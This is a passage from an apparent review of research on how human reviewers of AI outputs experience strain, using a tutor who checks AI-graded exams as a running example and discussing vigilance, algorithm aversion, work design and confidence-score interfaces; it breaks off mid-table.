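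People resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These results come from very few people, 12 in the first case and six in the second. Two more resolved defects in the smaller group would have raised its rate from 9% to 27%. The difference was just statistically significant (p = 0.046), and it remained significant when the researchers allowed for some defects being much harder to find than others. But across all silent defects, people did about equally well whether they had already seen a visible failure (40%) or not (39%). Seeing a failure may briefly improve performance, but a larger study would have to confirm this.

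The visible failures in this experiment also resembled flags that were always right, because failed checks and a comment marked them. A tutor who happens to notice full points on a blank page has no such marker and may not think to look for similar cases.

Worry, annoyance and curiosity can all prompt closer scrutiny, so scrutiny alone does not show how a reviewer felt. A watch recorded participants' heart activity and breathing, but neither differed reliably between correct code, silent defects and visible failures. Participants also completed the NASA-TLX after every task, but the paper does not report the results. In a separate set of interviews, one person recalled that an AI's citation of a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it". This describes a sudden return of attention. The person may also have felt some alarm, but did not mention it.

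### Algorithm aversion and early mistakes

AI errors might also have a longer-lasting effect on reviewers. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues reported that people became more averse to an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if it outperformed humans overall, a reaction that became known as *algorithm aversion*. For example, a tutor might regrade every exam by hand after seeing an AI give one absurd grade.

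*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) describes later research that complicates this picture. Turel and Kalhan (2023) found that experience can reduce distrust of algorithms. Nourani and colleagues (2021) found that people relied on a system more, and made more errors, when they saw its strengths before its weaknesses, which suggests that first impressions matter. Neither algorithm aversion nor low trust is in itself a sign of distress.

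Beck and colleagues tested the effect of early mistakes in an experiment with 2,784 people from an online research platform. Each participant checked ten figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables of companies' greenhouse gas emissions, though the researchers had chosen the figures. The first three figures were all correct for some participants and all incorrect for others. Everyone then checked the same seven figures, four of which were wrong.

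The early errors made no meaningful difference. Both groups were about equally accurate on the last seven figures and about equally likely to accept a wrong figure or change a right one. Beck and colleagues suggest that participants may have had firm beliefs about AI from the start or judged each figure afresh.

Some participants may also have missed the early errors. Nobody told them whether a figure was right, so they saw a failure only if they spotted the error themselves. Across the experiment, people caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the reporting rules. In addition, if early errors sharpened attention for only one figure, an average over seven would largely hide the effect. The result therefore fits the agent study, in which any benefit of a visible failure seemed to disappear after a single correct task.

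Participants' attitudes to AI mattered more than early errors. In a survey a week before the experiment, 1,230 of them rated their views of AI and automation. Those with less favourable views overlooked fewer errors and were more accurate, although they also changed more correct figures. Sceptical reviewers may therefore do better work, but the experiment didn't test whether scepticism makes the work more stressful.

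Participants also rejected fewer figures when each rejection took more effort because they had to enter the right figure. They overlooked more errors but made fewer needless changes, so their overall accuracy did not fall. Similarly, if a tutor has to justify every changed grade in writing, a doubtful grade becomes more of a burden and accepting it more tempting.

### Learning that one missed an error

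Reviewers who learn that they missed an error may come to doubt their own skill. They could then feel less able to cope, and the next batch of outputs could seem more threatening. Learning about the error could also correct a false sense of security. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants left 43 silent defects unresolved, and in 34 of those cases they had rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

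After three of the six tasks in that study, participants saw how their solutions had done. They resolved 10 of 36 silent defects before seeing this feedback and 18 of 35 afterward. They were no more likely to make extra checks than before, but their checks were better targeted and they more often understood the results of those checks. One participant, who had expected to pass all three tasks but failed one, suspected "a trap in the questions" and checked more thoroughly from then on.

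Practice could explain much of this improvement, because all participants saw their results and there was no comparison group that continued without them. Participants' average confidence on tasks with a silent defect hardly changed, from 4.17 to 4.09 out of 5, so poor results don't seem to have unsettled them much. However, failing a laboratory exercise harms nobody, and the researchers did not ask participants how their results made them feel.

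A miss at work may be harder to dismiss, partly because of *hindsight bias*, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once it is known. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who observed that an abnormality can become obvious even to jurors once someone points it out. The jurors then find it hard to excuse the expert who missed it. Reviewers may judge themselves just as harshly. A tutor who rereads an exam after an appeal knows where the error is and may forget how ordinary the grade looked among 200 others.

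The tutor also gets a skewed picture of the errors they miss. Students who lost points through an error are likely to appeal, while those who gained points or were graded correctly have little reason to write. Since most of the feedback is about mistakes, even a careful tutor could come to feel less capable than they are. To test this, researchers could show one group of reviewers only the errors they missed and another group both the errors they missed and those they caught, then ask how tense they feel before the next batch.

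## How the oversight job itself causes strain

A tutor who checks 200 AI grades against a deadline may end the day tense and tired even if the screen shows no confidence scores or warnings. Looking for rare errors is tiring, and the tutor may worry about being responsible for the grades or be unsure what the job requires. Unless a study includes a comparison group that sees no scores or warnings, researchers may mistakenly attribute this strain to them.

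### Watching for rare problems

Baggage screeners and air traffic controllers have to stay alert for long periods in case something unusual happens. Psychologists call this ability *vigilance* and its decline over time the *vigilance decrement*. The review *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques* (2019) cites a study in which people's detection of targets fell by 15% within 30 minutes on a monotonous task.

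In *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful*, Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews (2008) argue that monitoring is demanding because attention draws on a limited supply of mental resources, which a long watch uses up. Researchers had long thought that monitoring was undemanding and that people missed things because too little was happening to keep them alert. If that were so, boredom would be the main problem for reviewers.

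Researchers support the *resource theory* of vigilance with several kinds of evidence. Some experiments compare tasks that show people everything they need to make a judgement with tasks that require them to remember what they are looking for. Other studies use ultrasound to measure blood flow in the brain, which changes as performance declines. People also report a high workload during vigilance tasks. They become less engaged and more distressed, and both changes are larger when the task is harder.

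Researchers often measure this distress with the Dundee Stress State Questionnaire. One distress item in its short version is "I felt tense", according to *Metacognition, Hardiness, and Grit as Resilience Factors in Unmanned Aerial Systems*. This item fits activated negative affect.

Grier and colleagues (2003) rejected the idea that the vigilance decrement reflects "mindlessness", as the title of their paper, *The vigilance decrement reflects limitations in effortful attention, not mindlessness*, indicates. Robertson and colleagues had proposed this idea in 1997, meaning that people withdraw their effort from the task. Grier and colleagues tested it by measuring workload and stress in two types of vigilance task. Workload is relevant because people who had drifted off would be unlikely to report hard work.

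*Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* (2023) divides theories of vigilance into "underload" and "overload" accounts. Early underload theories could not explain why people find vigilance tasks effortful, tiring and stressful, but according to this review, newer theories of mindlessness and mind-wandering can. So the two sides now disagree more about why monitoring is stressful than about whether it is. The reason matters for confidence displays, because a score might give an underloaded tutor something interesting to follow up but add to what an overloaded tutor has to read.

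Monitoring can be demanding. *Validation of the Raw National Aeronautics and Space Administration Task Load Index* cites a 2015 analysis of published NASA-TLX workload scores, in which 174 monitoring-type tasks averaged about 52 out of 100, compared with about 42 for driving a car. The middle half of the monitoring scores ran from about 40 to 63. That range is about five times as wide as the 4.6-point gap between showing confidence as decimals and as traffic lights in the customer-service experiment, which suggests that the type of monitoring can affect workload more than the format of a confidence score. Display design can also matter. In the same paper, monitoring patients averaged 54.6 with conventional displays and 40.2 with displays designed to make a patient's condition easier to grasp.

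In a drone simulation by Wohleber et al., students' engagement fell sharply whether or not the software was reliable, so the drop probably came from the long, slow task rather than from the software's errors.

These findings apply best to reviewers who watch a system while it runs, since people doing vigilance tasks usually can't set their own pace and rarely have anything to find. A tutor with a pile of exams also has to concentrate for a long time, but has more control because they can take a break, choose which exam to open next and reread a difficult answer.

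### "AI brain fry"

More recently, Bedard, Kropp and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,488 US workers at large companies for the consulting firm BCG. In *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”*, they report that constant monitoring or excessive use of AI tools can cause mental fatigue, which they call "AI brain fry".

According to *‘AI brain fry’ is real* (Rogelberg, 2026), workers whose use of AI required a high degree of oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. Among workers with brain fry, 34% intended to leave their company, compared with 25% of those without it.

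Only 14% of AI users said they had ever experienced brain fry itself, according to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026). The question covered mental fatigue from "excessive use of, interaction with, and/or oversight of AI tools", so people who had never overseen AI could answer yes. A yes could also mean anything from one bad afternoon to exhaustion every week. Because the question named AI as the cause, people had to decide for themselves whether AI or something else had tired them.

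In the survey, "oversight" also includes work by people who are not assigned reviewers. Rogelberg's example of high oversight is reading and interpreting AI-written text, which anyone who drafts a report with a chatbot has to do. One finance director told the researchers about going back and forth with an AI to reframe ideas and organise material, until the director could no longer tell whether the result made sense. Unlike the tutor, who checks grades that a system has already given, the director was producing the work.

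The symptoms also suggest fatigue more than tension. Participants described mental fog, trouble focusing, slower decisions and headaches. Some described a "buzzing" feeling, which could involve high arousal, but the published figures don't show how many people felt tense or worried. They also don't distinguish between tools with and without confidence scores.

Differences between workers suggest that the job matters. ITPro reports that brain fry affected 26% of people in marketing and 18% in software engineering, but only about 9% of managers and leaders. According to Axios, the people most at risk used several tools or oversaw several AI agents. Brain fry was also less common where managers provided training and support. This could be because support helps people cope, or because companies that train people well also give them more reasonable workloads. BCG says only that AI tools "may be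 causing" the exhaustion, and adds that AI can reduce emotional exhaustion when it takes over repetitive tasks.

Rogelberg also describes an eight-month study, led by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, of a technology company with 200 employees. AI tools increased employees' workload, which later led to more burnout. Employees had more information to process and less separation between work and the rest of their lives. A university could cause the same problem by giving a tutor twice as many exams because the AI has already graded them. A better confidence display would only partly make up for this.

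### Five features of good work

The *SMART model*, which Parker and Knight developed for jobs in general, is one way to describe these causes of strain. It sorts job features into five groups and connects them to four psychological states. The last column shows the directions the theory predicts.

| Group | Features of the job | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulating | Varied tasks and skills, information to process, problems to solve | More challenge appraisals and more meaningful work |
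| Mastery | Feedback from the job and from other people, a clear role | More challenge appraisals and less activated negative affect |
| Autonomous | Control over decisions, timing and methods | More meaningful work |
| Relational | Social support, work that matters to others, contact with the people it helps | More meaningful work and a stronger sense of connection |
| Tolerable | Little overload, few conflicting demands, little conflict between work and home | Less activated negative affect |

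Parker and Knight first checked whether people's answers about their jobs fell into these five groups, using data from 1,107 workers and then from another 709. They then surveyed 573 workers three times, using job features from the first survey to predict the four states in the second and job satisfaction in the third. The states are *mediators*, steps through which a job feature might affect satisfaction. For example, a clearer role might make a tutor less tense, which might make the tutor more satisfied.

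Each of the five groups predicted later job satisfaction, either directly or through the mediators. Oeij, Dhondt and Vaas (2025), in *SMART Work Design and Modern Sociotechnical Theory*, report that the relationships in the final model were statistically significant and that tolerable work also had a direct positive relationship with satisfaction, so its benefits may not come only from reducing tension.

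Asking people at three different times makes it less likely that satisfaction explains how they described their jobs, but it doesn't rule out other causes. For example, a supportive boss could give more feedback and also make people less tense in other ways. The participants weren't chosen because they oversee AI, and the study didn't test any displays, so it supports the general claim that job design affects how people feel, but not the claim that confidence scores do.

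*Design Work to Prevent Burnout*, an article in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes a job that resembles some forms of oversight. A mining company introduced fully automated trains but kept more than 500 drivers in case the automation failed. Failures were rare, so the drivers mostly did simple tasks such as polishing the trains. Over half were dissatisfied with their jobs, and more than a third were bored at least half the time.

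The drivers also felt they were forgetting how to drive, and they were less confident when recovering a broken-down train. In terms of appraisal theory, long quiet periods had reduced one of their coping resources, which could make a rare failure more threatening. They tended to get feedback from their supervisors only when something went wrong, like a tutor who hears about grades only when a student appeals.

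Passive monitoring can cause problems in more than one part of the SMART model. Oeij and colleagues describe a project that used the model to assess staffing plans for a future submarine. The project identified long periods of passive monitoring as an intolerable demand, and the planners later changed the proposed staffing. Elsewhere, the model's developers warn that passive monitoring can make work less stimulating. A reviewer could therefore have too little to do and still find the job too demanding, much as vigilance research suggests.

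Oeij and colleagues also argue that the model lacks rules for designing an organisation, and that research of this kind tends to deal with the consequences of how work is organised rather than the causes. For example, if a university decides that one tutor must check 200 exams in an afternoon, a designer can make the tutor's screen clearer but can't change the deadline.

### Twelve people check an AI's grades

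The 2025 grading workshops by Faas and colleagues show how people reacted to overseeing an AI without a confidence display. The 12 participants, aged 20 to 32, worked in four groups of three, two of computer scientists and two of psychologists. All had graded students' work before but had hardly ever used AI to do it.

Each group attended two two-hour sessions. In the first, participants had 20 minutes to check the AI's grades for two exercises, with 41 answers each. They worked on paper, with a sample solution and the points assigned by OpenAI's o4-mini model. The model had also written the computer science answers, while the psychology answers came from real exams.

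Checking 82 answers in 20 minutes leaves less than 15 seconds for each. One computer science question, for example, was about when a short program would stop. The program keeps subtracting 2 from a number until it reaches 5, so it stops only if it starts with an odd number that is at least 5. One answer was that it stops for every number from 5 upwards and runs forever for smaller ones. The AI gave this answer 0 out of 2 points. To check the grade, a reviewer has to notice that 6 becomes 4 and then 2 without reaching 5, and then decide whether the correct part of the answer deserves credit.

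Most participants began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their grade with the AI's. All four groups later decided that this was inefficient and that they couldn't check everything in this way. Participants gave several reasons for having slipped back into grading:

- The printed answers looked like ordinary exams, and one psychologist said this brought back old habits.
- Some felt responsible for making sure that every grade was correct.
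- They knew little about how the AI worked, which made it hard to think about overseeing the system rather than grading the exams.

After discussing their first attempt, the groups preferred to check only some answers. They suggested looking at unusual answers and those with zero or full points, where they expected the AI to do worse. One group wanted to focus on students who might fail because the AI had been too strict. Participants also considered checking the answers that were easiest or most fun, which might make the work more pleasant but would not necessarily catch the worst errors.

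### What the participants felt

Participants mostly described negative experiences. All four groups felt that the AI gave them too little support, and three felt that checking its grades was extra work. Two groups mentioned frustration, two boredom and two tiredness, but only one described feeling stressed. Stress and frustration involve higher arousal than boredom and tiredness, so the same short task produced both high- and low-arousal unpleasant feelings.

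Responsibility for the grades made some people uneasy. A computer scientist said that somebody had to be responsible, "and we can't say it is the AI". Another looked for answers that had received too many points, because this seemed most efficient, but felt bad about taking points away from students. The first tried instead to keep students from failing because of an AI error, and had a more positive experience than the rest of the group. Everyone in the group had the same material, so their feelings may have depended partly on what they were trying to achieve.

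Sharing responsibility for the outcome with the AI made one psychologist feel less lonely and more secure about decisions. This might reduce strain, but it could also make a reviewer less careful. Other participants felt so responsible that they would have been willing to finish the checking in their free time.

The workshops' instructions may have influenced these reactions. They warned participants that this kind of work can be "very tiring, frustrating, and hard" and said that people had not been able to make AI systems more accurate by overseeing them, which could easily make someone feel useless. Afterwards, the researchers asked people how they had felt and why, but did not use a questionnaire to measure stress or mood. No comparison group graded the same answers without an AI, so some of the frustration may have come from grading 82 answers in a hurry.

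Faas and colleagues describe the task as having no direct time pressure. Participants didn't have to perform as well as possible in the 20 minutes and could use the time to try different approaches. But in the scenario, their professor allowed only 20 minutes for all the tests, and some participants may have taken this limit seriously.

The first session was also short, but the problem seems to persist over longer periods. Tutors who monitored an AI learning assistant for three months found the work boring and tiring too.

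### What the groups wanted to change

In the second session, each group designed a better screen on paper. Three of the four groups asked for certainty or confidence scores to help them understand the AI. The fourth group included the participant who wanted to start with the AI's least certain grades, so the idea came up in every group in some form. One group also wanted to know how accurate the AI was, a form of error information.

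Other changes were meant to stop reviewers from grading everything again. Two groups left out the buttons for accepting or rejecting individual grades and included only a button to finish the task. One of them also separated finding errors from fixing them. All four groups added ways to sort or group the answers so reviewers could focus on the most important ones.

Some ideas were mainly meant to make the work less lonely or dull. One group invented a "Board of Shame", where tutors could share funny or strange answers. Another added a penguin that would dance or smile when a student gave a good answer.

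Faas and colleagues combined these ideas with the SMART model to produce twelve points for designers to consider, which they do not intend as rules.

| Group | Consideration | Example for grading |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulating | Variety of skills | A mix of exercises, answer lengths and types of mistake |
| Stimulating | Meaningful oversight | A separate area for students close to the pass mark |
| Mastery | Understanding the AI | The AI's average certainty for each type of exercise |
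| Mastery | Understanding the role | A button to change a grade, but none to accept it |
| Mastery | Feedback | Statistics that show how an intervention changed the grades |
| Autonomous | Choice of timing | A place to save answers for later |
| Autonomous | Choice of method | Different ways to sort and group answers |
| Relational | Contact with colleagues | A way to share interesting answers |
| Relational | Connection to the people affected | Encouraging comments for students |
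| Relational | Relationship to the AI | A humanlike AI to discuss grades with, which may increase bias |
| Tolerable | Avoiding overload | Figures that help reviewers decide where to spend their time |
| Tolerable | Avoiding role conflict | A request for the AI to grade again, instead of direct corrections |

These considerations can conflict. More contact with students could make the work more meaningful but also increase the pressure to get every grade right. Faas and colleagues also warn that showing reviewers how many answers they have not checked could overwhelm them or make them think they should check everything. A progress bar that stops at 40 out of 200 might have this effect on a tutor who planned to read only 40 exams.

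### Where confidence scores fit in the model

Faas and colleagues' table also lists two psychological states, challenge appraisals and activated negative affect, next to the mastery considerations. Both states come from the SMART model and apply to the whole mastery group. That group includes understanding the AI, for which average certainty is the example given, but the table does not show that certainty scores themselves cause either state. The workshops did not measure either state with a scale.

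The table also doesn't show whether each state should increase or decrease, but the model's theory predicts this. People should feel less tense when they know what their job is and how well they are doing it. Faas and colleagues similarly say that uncertainty about one's role leads to negative feelings. A certainty score that helped a tutor understand the job should therefore reduce activated negative affect and make the work feel more like a challenge.

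It is less clear whether a score would do this. Parker and Knight's mastery group consists only of feedback and a clear role. Faas and colleagues added understanding the AI because participants thought that knowing more about it would have helped them understand their own role. So a score could make the tutor less tense only if it helped the tutor understand the AI and that understanding made the tutor's role clearer. Parker and Knight's surveys support only the link between a clearer role and less tension, and only for work in general.

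A lack of role clarity may also matter for depression, which is a different problem from tension. It predicted depression in a review of 33 studies with 19,926 people, cited in *SMART Work enables Mastery*, a page from Curtin University's research centre Transformative Work Design. The page also counts completing a whole piece of work as part of mastery. A tutor who used to grade exams from start to finish but now only checks an AI's grades might miss this, however good the scores are.

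A confidence score is also not feedback in the model's sense, because it doesn't measure how well the tutor is working. If the AI gives a grade with 60% confidence and the tutor changes it, the score doesn't show whether the change was right. A report of the errors the tutor caught and missed would be closer to what Parker and Knight mean by feedback, though it could also be upsetting.

Confidence scores could even increase strain. A percentage beside every grade might encourage the tutor to judge each grade separately, which is how the workshop participants ended up regrading everything. Showing the average score for each type of exercise instead might avoid this by directing attention to patterns. But if the average for one type was low, a tutor who felt responsible for every grade might reread all the answers of that type.

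The rules of the job may therefore determine whether scores help. Suppose the workshop participants had seen scores that marked 20 of the 82 answers as doubtful. Reading only those 20 would have given them a minute for each instead of less than 15 seconds. But they could have done this with a clear conscience only if the professor had agreed that the other 62 grades could go out unchecked.

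## Interface designs that may reduce strain

A university that can't give the tutor fewer exams or a later deadline can still change the interface the tutor uses. Unlike stress reappraisal, a better interface should change the demands of the work or the resources people have for meeting them. But an interface that makes the work easier may also make people more likely to miss errors.

One batch of exams can illustrate several of the design choices. Suppose the AI grades another 200 exams with these confidence scores, which are perfectly calibrated:

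| AI confidence | Grades | Expected errors |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 160 | 8 |
| 80% | 30 | 6 |
| 55% | 10 | 4.5 |
| Total | 200 | 18.5 |

### One average or a score for every output

In their 2025 study plan, Markus and colleagues distinguish *global* information, such as a system's overall accuracy, from *local* information about a single case. For a tutor checking 200 AI-assigned grades, one overall accuracy figure should demand less attention than a reliability score for each grade, but the individual scores should save time by showing the tutor which grades to check first.

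The average confidence in this batch is about 91%. A tutor who knows only that number and has time to check 40 exams might as well pick them at random, and would find 3.7 wrong grades on average. Checking the 40 exams with the lowest confidence scores would find 10.5, about seven more. Averages for each type of exercise would be more useful than the batch average if the errors were concentrated in a few types.

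There is some evidence that people respond strongly to an AI's track record. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment by Rechkemmer and Yin in which the AI's stated confidence affected whether people believed its answers were correct, but the accuracy they observed had a stronger effect on whether they accepted them.

A track record might also help people read individual scores. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, hospital staff found 44% of the days with the most uncertain forecasts of staff absences when they saw only an uncertainty band, and 75% when they also saw how last month's forecasts had turned out. But they did no better at finding the days with the least uncertain forecasts of patients' care needs (28% compared with 41%, not a significant difference). Staff always used the version with past forecasts last,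 so practice may explain the improvement.

Software can also score parts of an output separately. In a paragraph of AI-written feedback, confidence may be high for one claim and low for the next, and the software can highlight the low-confidence words. This could save the tutor from rereading the whole paragraph, but it could also produce several warnings instead of one.

### Percentages, frequencies, words and colours

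A score can help if its format lets the tutor understand it at a glance. Otherwise, working out what it means is another demand on the tutor.

Researchers have long recommended frequencies, such as "8 in 10", because many people find percentages hard to interpret. Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, tested this with 50 people who had no training in diagnosing skin cancer. Participants judged whether each of 15 skin images showed cancer, saw an AI's answer and could then change their own. The AI was right about 12 of the images. One group saw no confidence information, and the others saw one of three formats:

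- the AI's raw confidence as a percentage
- a better-calibrated percentage
- a sentence based on the calibrated percentage, for example that in 100 similar cases the AI would call 72 benign and be right about 51 of them

When participants disagreed with the AI, only those who saw frequencies were more likely to switch to its answer when its confidence was higher. Yet they were no better at resisting wrong advice. They switched to a wrong answer in 12 of 21 cases, compared with 8 of 18 in the group without confidence information. The four groups did not differ significantly, but with so few cases, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

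Cao and colleagues measured reliance, self-confidence and understanding, but not stress. A sentence also takes longer to read than a percentage, which matters more with 200 grades than with 15 images.

Later work suggests that difficulty with numbers may not be the main problem. Schäfer, Sipos and Müller-Brin (2025), in *'The AI is uncertain, so am I. What now?'*, found that uncertainty displays alone did not improve joint performance compared with AI recommendations alone. Adding guidance on what people and the AI could each do helped participants rely on themselves when they were right to do so, and somewhat improved joint performance. In exploratory analyses, the difficulty and uncertainty of the cases seemed to matter, while participants' numeracy and familiarity with the format did not. Cao and colleagues, by contrast, found that people more familiar with statistics may be more willing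 to switch to the AI's answer.

The tutor might learn from such guidance that the AI often misjudges unusual solutions, which an experienced tutor can assess well. This knowledge is a coping resource, so it might make a low score seem more manageable. That is an inference, because the findings are about performance, not feelings.

An AI can express uncertainty in words, which are easier to read than numbers but less precise. Microsoft's *Linguistic uncertainty expressions*, a page of design guidance, gives examples such as "I'm not sure, but it seems…". It warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and advises developers to test them with their actual users. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* describes one example, an experiment in which hedged answers made people less confident and less likely to accept the AI's advice, but not more accurate. A tutor who reads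 "I'm not sure" beside many of an AI's grades might lose confidence without finding more errors.

Colours are quick to read, but they hide differences within each band. One example in the plan by Markus and colleagues gives a green dot to scores above 0.70. At that threshold, 190 of the 200 exam grades would be green, including 14 of the 18.5 expected errors. If green started at 0.90, 160 grades would be green, with 8 expected errors. The threshold may therefore matter more than the choice between colours and numbers. That choice made no significant difference to workload in the customer-service experiment with traffic lights.

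An interface can also show a range, such as "6 to 8 points". *Missing Pieces* (2024) is a field study of gig drivers who used a tool that estimated their earnings. The researchers expected drivers to trust and rely on the tool less if it gave ranges instead of single figures, but trust did not differ significantly between the versions. They concluded that different ways of presenting uncertainty don't affect trust and reliance uniformly.

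### "80% sure" or "20% chance of error"

The second of these two labels might worry a tutor more, if Chen and Qu's result on losses and gains also holds for confidence scores. Evidence from reviewers is missing.

Stating the chance of error, rather than the confidence, makes it easier to see how risks add up. A tutor may feel safe with 160 grades that are each labelled "95% sure". If each is labelled "5% chance of error" instead, the tutor can easily work out that about eight are probably wrong. The tutor might then check more grades and find more errors, or might change correct grades out of excessive caution. A tutor reassured by the "95% sure" label might stop checking too early.

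Whichever wording a university chooses, it should use the same one throughout. A tutor used to high numbers being good could easily mistake a 5% chance of error for very low confidence.

### Confidence scores compared with other kinds of help

Designers can also offer explanations, questions or a record of past performance. *Engaging with AI* compared six such mechanisms in an experiment with 108 people, 18 for each mechanism. Participants answered 20 questions about planning meals for people with diabetes. They answered each question alone, then with an AI's suggestion, and then with the suggestion and one of the mechanisms.

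| Mechanism | What it involved | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence levels | Seeing the AI's confidence and one's own | Significant improvement (p = 0.004) |
| Performance chart | Seeing how well the AI and the participant had done over time | Not significant (p = 0.092) |
| Human feedback | Entering one's own confidence | Not significant (p = 0.674) |
| AI questions | Answering questions that prompted reflection | Not significant (p = 0.302) |
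| Text or visual explanation | Reading or seeing how the AI reached its suggestion | Significant for one (p = 0.018) but not the other (p = 0.673) |

According to the paper's abstract, text explanations helped, but according to its results section, visual ones did. The abstract also lists the performance chart among the mechanisms that significantly improved performance, although the p-value for the chart's effect was 0.092.

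The result for confidence levels is clearer, but participants saw these levels only after considering each question twice, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking about the question again. Having another group answer a third time without any new information would have made it possible to measure this effect.

Confidence levels also had the joint lowest "information load", at 0.602, compared with 1.965 for the AI's questions. The researchers calculated this figure for each mechanism rather than asking people how burdened they felt, so it is not a direct measure of strain. The questionnaires covered satisfaction, complexity, reliability, trust and perceived accuracy, but not tension. In the group with confidence levels, only perceived accuracy changed significantly, rising from 5.00 to 5.67. Satisfaction rose from 5.33 to 5.72, which could be due to chance.

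Any help an interface offers has to overcome a strong tendency to follow the AI. In 203 cases, a participant answered correctly before seeing a wrong suggestion from the AI. In 94 of these cases (46%), the participant then changed to a wrong answer.

According to Gesundheitsindustrie BW's *Explainable artificial intelligence increases the accuracy and endurance of dermatologists*, researchers tracked the eyes of 76 dermatologists who each assessed 16 images of moles and melanomas. The dermatologists showed fewer signs of cognitive stress with an AI that explained its diagnoses than with a standard one, though these signs probably reflect mental effort more than worry. They used the standard AI first, so growing familiarity with the task may also have contributed to the difference.

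Explaining why an AI is uncertain may do little to raise people's confidence in their own decisions. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, when the AI's certainty was low, that confidence averaged 5.68 out of 7 whether people saw an explanation of the uncertainty or no explanation.

Explanations can also take attention away from the material people are supposed to check. In a separate task in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, staff decided whether to accept AI suggestions for changing a shift plan. When the suggestions came with explanations, the median share of viewing time staff spent on the plan fell from 71% to 64%. Their confidence in their decisions was about the same either way. A tutor who reads the AI's reasons might also spend less time on the student's answer.

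### Sorting and filtering by confidence

Sorting puts the most doubtful grades at the top of the list, and filtering hides the rest. With either one, the tutor doesn't have to interpret 200 separate scores, and should save time and find it easier to decide where to start.

If the tutor reads only the 40 exams marked 80% or 55% in the batch of 200, the work takes two hours instead of ten, at three minutes per exam. Those 40 exams contain 10.5 of the 18.5 expected errors, so the tutor can find 57% of them. The other eight expected errors are in the exams marked 95%, which go out unread.

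Errors become rarer as the tutor reads further. The tutor finds about one error for every two exams at 55% confidence, one for every five at 80% and one for every 20 at 95%. At 95%, each additional error takes an hour to find.

Showing the AI's confidence in each grade could relieve a tutor whose professor has agreed that grades with 95% confidence can go out unread. The tutor knows when the job is finished and has enough time for every doubtful exam. Checking is also more rewarding, because about one in four of the 40 doubtful grades is wrong and the tutor's corrections clearly matter.

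Another tutor, who feels responsible for every student, might find the same filter worrying. Without the scores, they could hope that they had found most of the errors, but now they know that about eight of the 160 grades they didn't check are probably wrong, and they don't know which. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 160 are right is 0.95^160, or about 1 in 3,700. Checking them all would take another eight hours.

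The tutors have the same display and workload but differ in what they think their job requires and in how well they tolerate uncertainty. This comparison is an inference from appraisal theory, since none of the research described so far tests how filtering by confidence affects reviewers' feelings. *From Overload to Convergence* provides a little indirect evidence that a filter could bring relief. Its chart of probabilities reduced mental demand, effort and time pressure most when people had many issues to negotiate, so a filter might also help most with a long list.

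The filter could also miss more errors if the AI were overconfident. If only 85% of its "95%" grades were right, 24 wrong grades would go out unread instead of eight. The tutor would be unlikely to notice and might rely on the AI too much. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust*, participants wrongly relied on an overconfident AI 41% of the time, compared with 28% for a well-calibrated one.

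The tutor may not catch every error in the 40 exams on the list. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* describes an earlier study in which showing people the AI's confidence did not improve their decisions, because they also struggled with the cases the AI was unsure about. If the tutor caught only 70% of the errors in those 40 exams, about 11 of the 18.5 would remain. A list of only hard cases might also be more tiring than a mixed one.

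A filter that removes high-confidence cases from review can hide even errors that people are good at spotting. In the skin cancer experiment by Cao and colleagues, the AI classified one image as harmless with 94% raw confidence, but 86% of participants had recognised it as cancer. Participants tended to suspect cancer in general, which may explain part of their success.

As a precaution, the tutor could also read a random sample of the unread exams. Reading 20 of the 160 takes an hour and should turn up about one error if the scores are well calibrated. Finding four or more would be a good reason to distrust the scores, since that would happen less than 2% of the time if they were well calibrated. Finding one error or none is less informative, because it would still happen about 18% of the time if 15% of these grades were wrong. The worried tutor might welcome the sample as a limited check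 on the AI, or might find one error and feel obliged to read everything.

### Control over when information appears

A screen can show a confidence score from the start, after the tutor has formed an opinion, or only when the tutor asks for it. Delaying the score should protect the tutor's independent judgement, and showing it on request should give the tutor more control, which helps people cope with stress.

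Researchers have tested forced delays more than designs that leave people a free choice. Markus and colleagues summarise experiments that slowed people down to make them consider each AI recommendation carefully. Participants relied less on wrong advice, but they needed more mental effort and did not find the interaction pleasant. A forced delay may therefore reduce missed errors but add to strain.

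People who decide first can also find out whether the AI agrees with them. In the experiment by Cao and colleagues, participants' confidence rose by an average of 14 points out of 100 when the AI gave the same answer as they had, and they changed their answer in only 6 of 375 cases. Such agreement could make a tutor less tense, but the tutor and the AI may both be wrong. For one image that the AI misjudged, 88% of participants had already made the same mistake.

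If scores appeared only on request, an anxious tutor might open all 200, while one who copes by avoiding problems might open none and miss every warning. A compromise would be to show scores below a cut-off automatically and keep the others one click away. With a cut-off of 90%, the tutor would automatically see 40 of the 200 scores. But the tutor might assume that a grade without a score is certain to be right. The effect of any of these options on reviewers' feelings is unknown.

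### Feedback on the effect of interventions

A tutor who corrects a grade sees the new number at once, but it is harder to see whether a comment on an AI's behaviour has changed anything. Showing reviewers what their interventions changed should give them a clearer sense of their role and of how well they are doing.

The most detailed evidence comes from a three-month field study of eight tutors, published by Faas and colleagues in October 2026. On a university statistics course, 159 students had 2,493 interactions with an AI learning assistant, far too many for the tutors to review in full. The tutors commented on some of the anonymised conversations, besides teaching and grading. The researchers attended 12 weekly meetings, held workshops after six and twelve weeks, and gave the tutors four questionnaires.

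At the first workshop, the tutors' biggest concern was that they didn't know whether their comments had any effect. Seven of the eight raised it. In week 9, the researchers introduced six changes, which the tutors used for about three weeks.

| Change | What it did | How tutors responded |
|---|---|---|
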